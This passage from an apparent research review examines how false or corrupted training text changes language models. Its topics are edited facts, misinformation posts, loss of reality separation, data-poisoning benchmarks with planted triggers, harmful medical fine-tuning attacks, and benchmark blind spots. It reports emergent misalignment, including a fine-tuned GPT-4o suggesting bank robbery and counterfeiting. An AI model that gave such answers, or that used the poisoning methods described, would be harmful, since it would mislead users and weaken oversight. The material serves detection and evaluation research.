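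Counting how often the model picks the false card also misses part of the altered fact's influence, because conflicting answers can lead the model to a third card, like Lisbon in the example. In the smallest model at the higher dose, accuracy on the separating questions fell from 68.7% to 54.7%, while accuracy on the others rose slightly. Much of the model's decline in the game therefore came from the altered fact, including on boards where it picked neither capital. A repair can also fix direct answers without fixing game play, as in one study where training on the true capitals left game play near chance.

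### Edited facts in multi-step questions

Researchers who edit facts in models had already met a similar problem. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models with multi-hop questions, which require a model to chain two or more facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The researchers edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using ROME, which rewrites weights in one layer. The edited model recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 40.5% of the original questions before editing.

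*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of consequences. For example, editing who a model says a person's mother is should also change its answer about the person's siblings, but not about their date of birth. Average scores for the editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%, even though the test included only edits that had succeeded and questions the model could answer beforehand. It worked better to leave the weights alone and start the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact.

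Ordinary training on new facts has the same weakness. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts that the models didn't know. The models recalled 97% to 100% of these facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required combining two of them. When the researchers copied a model's internal values for the subject of the question from one layer to another, accuracy on these questions rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are an upper limit because the researchers used the layers that worked best. The copying added no new information, so the models had stored more than they could use.

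*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) separates two kinds of multi-hop question that earlier averages had mixed. For example, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan. In the first kind of question, the new fact is the last step, so the answer is "Japan". Models trained on the new fact answered these correctly 81% to 89% of the time. In the second kind, the model must combine the new fact with one it already knew, such as when it is asked for the head of state of that person's country. The trained models answered only about 30% of 213 such questions correctly, while the untrained models answered 51% to 54% of the same chains correctly with their original facts.

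To find the cause, Shi examined the model's internal values at the phrase that stands for the new country. The measurements came from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, near the last layer where the next step still uses these values. The values were closer to the new answer than to the old one in 23% of questions before training and only 38% after it. Replacing them with the values the original model has when it reads the new answer in a neutral sentence raised accuracy from at most 28% to about 55%. The model could therefore still perform the second step. Training had taught it to output the new answer but had done little to change the values it used for further reasoning.

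The same explanation could apply to the game, where a model has to retrieve a country's capital and then compare it with four cities, but nobody has tested this. The size of the gap probably also depends on the training text. Shi trained on one sentence and six paraphrases per fact, and Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues got models to reason with planted claims by training on thousands of varied documents about each claim.

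### When the model writes out the steps

Writing out intermediate steps can lead a model to use a falsehood it has learned. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), four models learned invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when asked directly where someone's spouse was born, but they usually answered correctly when they wrote out the steps. They could also answer correctly without the steps if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if they had already learned one of the facts in pretraining. In Zhong and colleagues' test, writing out the steps raised the edited GPT-J's accuracy from 7.4% to 19.9%.

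Tian and Rizoiu saw the same effect with false capitals. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the currency used in a country's capital. When it gave only the answer, it said France uses the euro. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then "Pound Sterling". Only four questions, all from one training run, met every condition for a clean comparison, and all four followed this pattern. Among all 231 questions about the target countries, the model gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when it named the capital first and once when it didn't.

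The direct answers may have been right because the model had learned that France uses the euro, so it didn't need the capital to answer. But the result is still a reason to test models both with and without written reasoning, especially since many current models reason at length before they answer.

The consistency that Smolin and Wilder found in highly capable models also held across settings. A formula fitted to two kinds of task, such as medical screening and a deduction game, could predict a model's decisions in a third, such as forecasting social science experiments. In those tests, however, the models formed their beliefs from evidence in the prompt. The nearly unaffected play of Qwen3.5-9B suggests that a false sentence seen thousands of times in training may not have the same influence on a model's decisions.

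A model can also go along with a falsehood it has never adopted. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 300 false claims, and the models corrected 80% to 99% of them. When the researchers placed the same claims inside routine writing tasks, the models failed to correct 19% to 90% of the claims they had corrected before, depending on the model. The tasks included instructions that discouraged extra comments, and the researchers tried up to ten versions per claim, so a typical request would probably cause fewer failures. A test therefore has to leave the false claim out of the prompt to show that a false summary comes from training.

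### The bushfire posts

The bushfire experiment meets that condition. On 6 January 2020, police in the Australian state of New South Wales announced legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people for bushfire-related offences. According to CNN (2020), police had charged 24 people with lighting fires deliberately. Another 53 had broken a fire ban, and 47 were accused of dropping a lit cigarette or match. Social media posts presented the total as the number of arsonists. *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?*, a fact check by the Australian news agency AAP, quotes a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. about "more than 180 alleged arsonists".

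Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages based on Facebook posts that made this claim. Two matched controls were trained on corrected versions of the posts or neutral text in the same places. The main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the overview of experiments and the detailed appendix both call it Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is probably right. Each run used 256,000 tokens, and the false passages accounted for 4,500 of them, or 1.76%. The training data for all the models also included true passages about related police figures, including the real total of 183. False passages therefore made up less than 100% of the training text on this topic, but the exact share can't be calculated from the published details.

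The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts that never stated the false claim. Over three training runs, models trained on the false posts said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. Requests for a briefing produced the claim in seven of nine answers.

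Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, as in "13 people were arrested for arson". Searching the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false claims.

The three runs on false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions out of 12, while no control run produced more than one. If the type of text made no difference, the false-post run would rank first in all three sets at most one time in 27. The result is unlikely to be chance, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. All three used the same claim, and "arrested for arson" may be unusually easy to learn because it is short and familiar from other news about fires.

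The share of false tokens was much smaller than in the game, though still more than a thousand times the lowest share in the vaccine experiment. In another run with 25 false passages, or 0.44% of tokens, the model said in 6 of 12 answers that arrests had been made. This suggests that 100 passages may have been more than necessary, but a single run can't establish how the effect depends on the share of false tokens.

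### The number and the wording

To find out what in the posts led models to learn the false claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. They trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
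| 24 | Charges over allegedly deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charges over allegedly deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the arrest claim from the wording, and the number had little effect on it. In another 180 answers to the earlier prompts, again only the models trained on the arrest wording clearly asserted arrests. On the four main questions, these models never described anyone as charged over deliberately lit fires, while models trained on the other wording did so in at least half of their answers. A fact-checker who corrected only the number in such posts would leave most of the false claim in place.

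Even when the training passages had the correct number and wording, only 1 of 12 answers gave the complete claim, including that the charges were unproven. A model this small may learn a phrase more easily than a figure and its legal context.

### Decisions after the number fades

The researchers also asked the models trained on the Facebook posts how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. They checked each answer against two limits, 50 and 100. The true number, 24, is below both, so an answer above either limit would lead to a wrong decision, such as sending unneeded extra investigators.

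A quarter of the way through training, the models trained on false posts answered "183" in 22 of 48 replies. By the end, they gave that answer in only 3, but wrong decisions had risen from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the replies that had been 183 were now 133, which is also above both limits.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models forgot the exact number but kept the impression that it was large. The controls make this less certain. Wrong decisions also rose from 55 to 68 in models trained on neutral text, and those models often answered "133" without having been trained on the false posts. The shared passages included the real total of 183, which the models may have confused with the number of charges. If the neutral models show what would have happened without the false posts, those posts account for at most 18 of the 86 wrong decisions at the end. The gap between the two groups had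 been 23 earlier in training. Models trained on corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions, and none of the models gave the right number at the end.

When the researchers explained the difference between the legal categories in the prompt, the models trained on false posts no longer claimed in any of their 12 answers that there had been arrests, though three answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

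## Damage beyond the false claim itself

Training on false text can change answers unrelated to the false claim. Alber and colleagues' models wrote more harmful text about medical concepts that the false articles hadn't targeted, and false capitals made Tian and Rizoiu's models less accurate in the guessing game overall. Other researchers have tested whether false text affects a model's general knowledge and reasoning, whether the model can still tell real things from invented ones, and whether it starts to behave harmfully. These changes appear at different doses of false text and probably have different causes.

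### Commonsense and logic scores

Churina and colleagues gave their models four tests unrelated to the 52 facts in the training text. HellaSwag, which Alber and colleagues also used, tests scene completion. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. HH-RLHF contains pairs of better and worse assistant responses, and the fourth test uses logic puzzles from a collection called BBEH. The ranges below cover runs with 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% false text, each averaged over seven or eight snapshots.

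| Test | 3 billion parameters, before | After | 7 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.529 | 0.367–0.408 | 0.579 | 0.309–0.365 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.242 | 0.236–0.255 | 0.258 | 0.246–0.259 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.487 | 0.482–0.486 | 0.489 | 0.482–0.484 |
| BBEH logic | 0.860 | 0.790–0.809 | 0.472 | 0.733–0.814 |

The drop in HellaSwag scores is severe. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25, and the larger model lost between 65% and 82% of its lead over guessing. But the share of false text made little difference. The larger model's score fell by 0.265 when 10% of the text was false and by 0.214 when all of it was. Ten times as many falsehoods should have done more damage if they had caused the loss.

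In a control run, Churina and colleagues trained the smaller model on true statements only, and its HellaSwag score still fell by 0.15 to 0.17 in the later snapshots. In the runs with false text, the worst snapshots of the same model were 0.17 to 0.18 below the starting score. Churina and colleagues call the control's loss modest and attribute the rest to the false data, but these figures leave almost no additional loss to attribute. Thousands of training steps on passages about 52 facts seem to have caused most of the damage, whether the passages were true or false. The larger model lost more and had no such control, so falsehoods may have contributed to its loss.

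The paper also gives effect sizes of up to 45 standard deviations for the fall in HellaSwag scores. Those standard deviations measure variation among snapshots of a single run, so they don't show how much a second run would differ.

The models' written explanations also suggest general damage. When Churina and colleagues prompted early snapshots to justify a false answer, the models produced fluent arguments, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. After about 1,000 steps, many explanations turned into loops or imitations of the social media posts in the training text. When prompted to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, one model generated a request for tips on neighbourhoods to stay in. The larger model broke down similarly when only 10% of its training text was false. True posts in the same style would probably have had the same effect.

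The stable scores on TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF are weak evidence that nothing else changed. If the HH-RLHF score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better response, 0.487 is about what guessing would give, and the score had no room to fall. The TruthfulQA scores were also low from the start.

Churina and colleagues suggest that the larger model improved at logic because the false text reduced interference from the meaning of words. A faulty starting score seems more likely. Before training, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored only 0.472, which is odd because a smaller model from the same family scored 0.860. After training, the two scored about the same. The larger model may, for example, have first given its answers in a format the scoring program didn't recognise. Training it on true statements would show whether falsehood contributed to the rise.

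### Real, fictional and invented entities

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that synthetic document finetuning can make a model treat unrelated, invented things as real. To measure this, they ask questions such as "Is tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of the two possible completions:

p(entity) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

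reality separation = average p of real entities − average p of entities that don't exist

A separation of 100 points means the model distinguishes the two groups perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't distinguish them at all. Nutter and colleagues average over seven wordings, several system prompts and about 150 people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. They score famous fictional names, such as the Millennium Falcon, separately from names they made up, such as tavoxidine.

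Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B on five false claims, one at a time, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each run used 10,000 false documents, 5,000 ordinary web documents and 5,000 instruction examples. The gap between the models' belief in real entities and their belief in made-up ones fell from 87.3 to 67.4 points. About 13 points of the drop came from greater belief in made-up entities and 7 from greater doubt about real ones.

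Between 25% and 38% of the way through training, after 2,500 to 3,750 false documents, separation had already fallen to 60.3, lower than it was at the end. Nutter and colleagues don't report separation for fewer documents, so the number at which the loss begins is unknown.

Sutradhar and Roger repeated the test on 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They paired 24 invented entities with comparable real ones, for example the made-up mineral orrenite with olivine. The average separation between the real and invented entities fell from 93.8 to 62.0 points. The models still recognised the real entities, with an average probability of 96.3%, but the figure for invented ones rose from 0.8% to 34.3%. For famous fiction such as Hogwarts, it rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%.

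| Model and training text | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, one false claim | 87.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, one false fact | 93.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, about 1,000 tagged facts | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, documents about an AI's hidden habit | 87.4 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, documents about an AI's hidden habit | 78.0 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, documents about an AI's hidden habit | 83.8 | 77.0 |

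The largest losses followed training on documents about an AI system with a hidden habit, such as promoting animal welfare. These corpora may do more damage because they present invented entities as real, and at least one was four times as large as the false-fact corpora. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, lost only 6.8 points, but it accepted the invented entities less readily than the smaller models did.

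The forced choice between "real" and "fictional" may exaggerate the problem. Real entities already score close to 100%, so a general bias toward the word "real" would mostly raise the scores of entities that don't exist. The log-likelihood margin of "real" over "fictional" rose by about 4.2 for invented entities and 3.5 for famous fiction, by a rough calculation from Sutradhar and Roger's averages. A general bias toward "real" could account for much of both increases.

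A model can also show less damage in its written answers than in a forced-choice test. When Nutter and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the animal-welfare documents, its forced-choice score for famous fiction rose from 4.7% to 39.8%. In written answers judged by another model, the Olmo model treated famous fiction as real 2% of the time both before and after training.

Internal measurements suggest that the damage goes beyond wording. After Qwen3-14B was trained on the hidden-habit documents, truth probes trained on unrelated facts separated real from made-up entities by 9.7 points instead of 30.0. In this case, though, the main change was that real entities looked less real to the probes. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that unrelated control beliefs stayed largely stable on truth probes in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so established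 facts may be safer than unfamiliar names.

The loss also depends on when the documents are added to training. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on equal amounts of animal-welfare documents and web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. A matched control was trained on web text of the same length in place of the documents. The finished model accepted the entities named in the documents, but its score for other made-up entities was only 5 points above the control's. Adding the same documents after post-training caused much more damage. False text in a pretraining corpus may therefore harm reality separation less than most of these experiments suggest, though this comparison covers only one corpus, which was about a habit rather than a false fact.

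### Harmful conduct after training on wrong advice

A model trained to give wrong answers on one subject can start to behave badly on others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, with 6,000 questions in each: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of the models trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

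The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers produced misaligned ones in all eight areas, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. A later paper, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), gives examples in which training on bad medical advice led to harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics.

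Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong examples in two areas, health advice and computer code, while keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong. For code, it appeared when 75% of the answers (4,500 examples) were insecure, and the effect was mild. For the other seven areas, they report only the all-wrong and all-correct versions, so the thresholds for those areas are unknown.

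*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained on a different mixture, half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Most of these models showed almost no broad misbehaviour.

| Model | Wrong examples | Other examples | Share wrong | Broad misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Health advice | Correct health advice | 25% | Present |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Secure code | 75% | Mild |
| Qwen3-8B | Risky financial advice | Ordinary chat | 50% | 18% of answers |
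| Qwen3-8B | Medical or extreme-sports advice | Ordinary chat | 50% | Negligible |
| Gemma-2-9B | Financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | Ordinary chat | 50% | Negligible |
| Qwen3-14B | Medical advice | None | 100% | 15% of answers |
| Qwen3-14B | Risky financial advice | None | 100% | 17% of answers |

The last two rows come from Nutter and colleagues. The medical results don't fit a single threshold. GPT-4o changed when a quarter of the medical advice in its training data was wrong, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B did not change when all of the medical advice was wrong but half the training examples were about other things. Ordinary chat in the training data may protect a model by reinforcing its usual behavior on other topics. The models, datasets and graders also differed, so the mixture may not be the only reason for the different results.

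The test questions could explain part of the difference between subjects. Ten of the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used concern health, so a model trained on bad health advice had more chances to give bad answers about its training subject than one trained on code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excludes such cases with a stricter definition, which requires an answer to be misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. Its example is the question "How do I make a quick buck?", one of eight in a common test set. Bad answers to that question alone could give a model trained on financial advice a misalignment rate of 12.5%, which is most of the 17% that Nutter and colleagues report.

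All these percentages are shares of a fine-tuning set, so they provide little evidence about pretraining. At 200 tokens per answer, 1,500 wrong answers total 300,000 tokens, or about 0.000005% of a pretraining corpus the size of Olmo 3's. In pretraining, those answers would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and the model would go through post-training afterwards. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.

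### Forgetting, unreliable text or a persona?

If the damage came only from a model forgetting what it doesn't practise, true text should do as much harm as false text. That fits the HellaSwag scores but not the harmful conduct, which correct advice did not cause. The conduct was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all of the misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly restore lost knowledge, especially when they cover a different subject.

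Forgetting better explains some of the loss of reality separation. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on each false claim, then added the resulting parameter changes to the post-trained version, a method they call grafting. They compared this with training the post-trained version directly until belief in the false claim was about equally strong.

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claim | Reality separation | Average score on capability tests |
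|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8% | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Direct training, stopped early | 84.2% | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8% | 80.5 | 78.1 |

A model can therefore adopt a falsehood with little damage to anything else. Much of the harm seems to come from overwriting what the model learned in post-training. But forgetting can't explain all of the harm, because Sutradhar and Roger's models lost a third of their separation while their scores on three capability tests changed by no more than noise.

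Alternatively, the model may learn that the text comes from a setting where claims are unreliable. It should then doubt real things more, but in Sutradhar and Roger's test it only believed in more invented things. It may instead have learned that anything described confidently is real. If so, a tag at the start of each document should confine the lesson to tagged text. When Nutter and colleagues added such a tag to the hidden-habit documents, belief in made-up entities after training was 27.7%, compared with 58.8% without the tag. However, the tag also weakened the habit that the documents were meant to teach, so it may have weakened all the effects of training.

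The persona explanation has the best evidence, but only for behaviour. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character that would give such advice, along with its other traits. Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activations into features. One feature responds to quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were wrong, even though the tests did not yet show any misbehaviour.

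This toxic persona doesn't explain factual errors. Strengthening the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements. False statements increased with a different feature, which was linked to sarcasm. Nutter and colleagues also found that a model could lose reality separation without behaving worse. After training on the animal-welfare documents, their post-trained Qwen3-14B gave misaligned answers 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the control.

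Four matched controls would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Control text | What equal damage would mean |
|---|---|
| True statements on the same topic | Narrow training is enough, and falsehood isn't needed |
| True documents about things the model has never heard of | Unfamiliar names cause the loss of reality separation |
| Wrong answers that the user asked for, such as false options for a quiz | Wrong content matters more than a persona that misleads people |
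| Tagged false documents, with enough training to make belief in the claim equally strong | The model doesn't confine the lesson to one kind of text |

Churina and colleagues ran the first control for one model size, and OpenAI's correct-advice runs serve the same purpose for conduct. The second control would be the most useful addition for reality separation. Neither Nutter and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger report a model trained on thousands of accurate documents about, say, a newly discovered mineral, and such a model might also start to believe that tavoxidine exists.

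## Why standard benchmarks miss adopted falsehoods

Developers usually check a model's knowledge with general benchmarks, which contain very few questions about any one claim. MedQA, one of the exams on which the corrupted medical models scored as well as the clean ones, has 1,273 questions. If 10 of them touch on an affected topic, and false training text turns 2 right answers into wrong ones, the score falls by 2/1,273, or 0.16 percentage points. For a model that gets 30% of the questions right, the standard error (the typical chance variation from the choice of questions) is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,273), or 1.3 points, which is eight times the drop.

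In general, if *k* of a benchmark's *n* questions concern the topic and the model newly fails a fraction *f* of them, it loses *fk* questions, so

fall in score = (*k* / *n*) × *f*

The first factor is the topic's coverage and the second is the flip rate. In the example, they are 0.79% and 20%.

### How many questions a test needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their average scores. This removes much of the noise, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the false text changed only answers on its own topic, six new errors and no new right answers would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

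Two separately trained copies of a model also differ on questions unrelated to the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy on the true capital of Spain and another on a false one, and the two copies' MMLU scores were just 0.31 points apart. But only the truthful copy got 768 questions right, and only the misled copy got another 724 right, so the copies differed on 10.6% of the 14,042 questions.

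Miller's sample-size formula, adapted here to right-or-wrong answers, gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level:

questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (*b* + *d* − *d*²) / *d*²

*d* is the expected fall in score, and *b* is the fraction of questions on which the copies differ for unrelated reasons. In a targeted test, every question concerns the topic, so *d* equals the flip rate. The table assumes *b* is 10%.

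| Flip rate | Questions needed, targeted test | Questions needed, benchmark with 10 relevant questions per 1,273 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 460 | 5.1 million |
| 10% | 150 | 1.3 million |
| 20% | 51 | 320,000 |
| 50% | 11 | 53,000 |

(At very small counts, an exact test needs a few more.) Halving a topic's coverage roughly quadruples the benchmark size needed, so making a general benchmark somewhat longer hardly helps.

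The targeted questions need to differ from one another. Miller found that the standard error on one reading benchmark, which asks several questions about each passage, was three times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping. Fifty paraphrases of one question may likewise provide little more information than a few. Adding questions also doesn't reduce chance differences between training runs, so each model in the comparison needs to be trained several times.

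### Questions that hide the error

Even a question on the right topic may not expose the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu trained another copy of the same model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. In a direct test of the spleen's location, the log-likelihood margin was 7.9 in favour of the truth after truthful training and 3.2 in favour of the falsehood after false training. All 12 location probes switched from favouring the truth to favouring the falsehood. But only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the model trained on the false text correctly answered the only two that ask where it is.

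Multiple-choice options can keep a model from repeating a falsehood it has learned. A model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of France can't give that answer if the options are Paris, Lyon, Nice and Marseille, and it may well pick Paris. In another experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the false capital on all 55 open prompts, but it got 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions right and rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. The training used no true statements about the target countries and adjusted the model only on the answer words, so the model may have learned to give the false city only for one kind of prompt.

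Some benchmarks, such as PubMedQA, also supply the evidence. In the bushfire experiment, when the prompt contained the correct police figures, every model, including those trained on the false posts, chose them over the wrong ones in all 10 comparisons. Evidence doesn't always have this effect, though. Eleven of the 55 open prompts about capitals stated the true answer, and the model gave the false one anyway.

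A weak model has few right answers to lose. With four options per question, a model that either knows an answer or guesses needs to know only about 7% of the answers to score 30%. Such a model would get about 3 of the 10 affected MedQA questions right before any false training, so getting all 10 wrong afterward would lower its score by only 0.24 percentage points.

### The same models can appear better or worse

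Without a matched control, a benchmark can also show a large loss that the false claims did not cause. The false-capital model scored 4.39 points below the original on MMLU, but its truthful control lost nearly as much. In the spleen experiment, the misled model scored 8.0 points below the original but only 0.2 below its truthful control. On MMLU's 135 anatomy questions, the original model got 106 right, the truthful control 84 and the misled model 85.

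Without a control, a loss can also go unnoticed. When Tian and Rizoiu put five worked examples before each question, the false-capital model scored 72.08%, apparently unchanged from the original model's 72.07%. But the truthful copy, which served as the control, scored 73.24%, so the false-capital model did 1.16 points worse than its control, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 1.65 points.

That interval accounts only for variation in which questions are chosen, but the result also depends on how the test presents them. On the moral scenarios in MMLU, the misled copy scored anywhere from 13.3 points below the truthful one to 8.4 points above it, depending on the order of the answer options. One reason is that truthful training made the model favor option D. The truthful copy picked D 40.6% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the original and 28.8% for the misled copy.

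Whether the misled copy scores higher or lower over the whole benchmark depends on the method of correcting for option order. It was 0.48 points ahead when Tian and Rizoiu averaged its accuracy over different orders, but 2.45 points behind when they averaged each option's log probability over the orders before picking an answer. A change of a point or two in the total score is therefore very weak evidence of whether a model has learned something false.

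### Two benchmarks of corrupted models

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters after fine-tuning on data in which about 1% of the examples were planted. The models learned to insert a chosen year into poems, and on average did so in 64.5% of them. Over MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average size of the change in score, up or down, was one point. The paper's conclusion gives one point as the largest drop, but one score fell by 2.4 points and another rose by 3.4.

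These tests contain no requests for poems, so they couldn't detect the planted habit at any flip rate. The score changes that did occur could come from the fine-tuning itself, because Sun and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, not with copies fine-tuned on clean data. An inserted year also isn't a false belief, so the result illustrates the coverage problem but doesn't measure how often models adopt falsehoods.

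In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two matched copies of GPT-4o for each of three subjects, one on sound answers about patients and one on harmful answers. They compared the copies' exam scores and their recommendations for real patients.

| Subject | Recommendation measured | Rate, sound → harmful training | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
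|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Vaccine | 99.5% → 20.4% | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drugs | Dangerous combination | 0.5% → 60.2% | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Diagnostic tests | MRI scan | 45.5% → 97.0% | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe the exam scores as level, but two of the nine differences are unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone. One is the 6.5-point fall on PubMedQA after harmful training on drugs, which is about three standard errors. This fall may not mean much, because the three soundly trained copies also differed by up to 6.1 points on that exam. The 3.7-point fall on MedMCQA after harmful training on vaccines is more convincing, because the soundly trained copies differed by at most 1.2 points on that exam.

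So a benchmark can detect some damage when *all* the fine-tuning answers on a subject are harmful. But the drop in score is small compared with the 79-point drop in vaccine recommendations, and it is noticeable only in comparison with the matched copy, because a score of 69.9% would not look suspicious by itself.

### What can find an adopted falsehood

More specific tests do better, but each depends on the tester knowing something in advance.

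| Method | What the tester needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired true and false probes | The topic, the true answer and a likely false one | A preference for the false answer, or a shift toward it | Claims that nobody thought to test |
| Open-ended answers, graded claim by claim | The topic and a reliable reference | Reworded or altered versions of the falsehood | Claims that seldom come up |
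| Comparison with an earlier version | The earlier model, and often both models' internal values | The subject of recent, narrow training | Sparse false text mixed with much other text |
| Screening for hidden triggers | The unwanted behaviour | Some short trigger phrases | False beliefs, which need no trigger |

### Paired probes by topic

A paired probe measures the log-likelihood margin between the true and false answers, so it can reveal a shift toward the falsehood before the model's preferred answer changes. It also avoids the noise from sampling a written answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging it out lets a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller.

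The probes should include facts that the false text did not contradict. In the spleen experiment, Tian and Rizoiu added three probes about what the spleen does, and the misled model still favoured the true answer on all three. They also ran five unrelated control probes. On two of these, at least one of the trained copies preferred a wrong answer. A tester without a truthful copy for comparison could easily mistake such an error for a planted falsehood.

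Testing many claims at once produces false alarms. With 1,000 claims and a 5% threshold, about 50 would look affected even in an undamaged model. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 solves this but triples the number of questions, from 51 to about 160 per claim at a flip rate of 20%. Screening every claim with a few questions, then retesting the suspicious claims with new ones, takes fewer questions overall. Corrections of this kind can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

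*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further checks. A null test compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. An equivalence test checks a claim that nothing changed. The tester decides in advance how large a change would matter, then checks whether the data rule it out. On zero-shot MMLU, the 95% interval for the false-capital model's change against its control runs from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24. This rules out a loss of one point, but the model could still hold a false belief about Spain.

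Paired probes, which compare a true answer with a false one, still depend on the tester guessing which false answer the model learned. If the tester compares Madrid with Barcelona as the capital of Spain, a model that has learned the capital is Beijing may still prefer Madrid and pass. Asking the model to write its own answer as well would catch this. Neither test shows how deeply the model holds the false claim. Testing that requires asking the model to reason about related questions and challenging its answers.

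### Open-ended answers, graded claim by claim

Written summaries can expose a falsehood even when the tester doesn't know its exact form. The bushfire models, for example, produced claims of arson arrests with several different numbers. The grader needs a reliable account of the facts and a separate label for each claim. Two annotators graded 240 of these answers without knowing how the models had been trained. They agreed on all 240 about whether the answer contained a claim of arson arrests, but on only 126 about whether it responded to the question at all.

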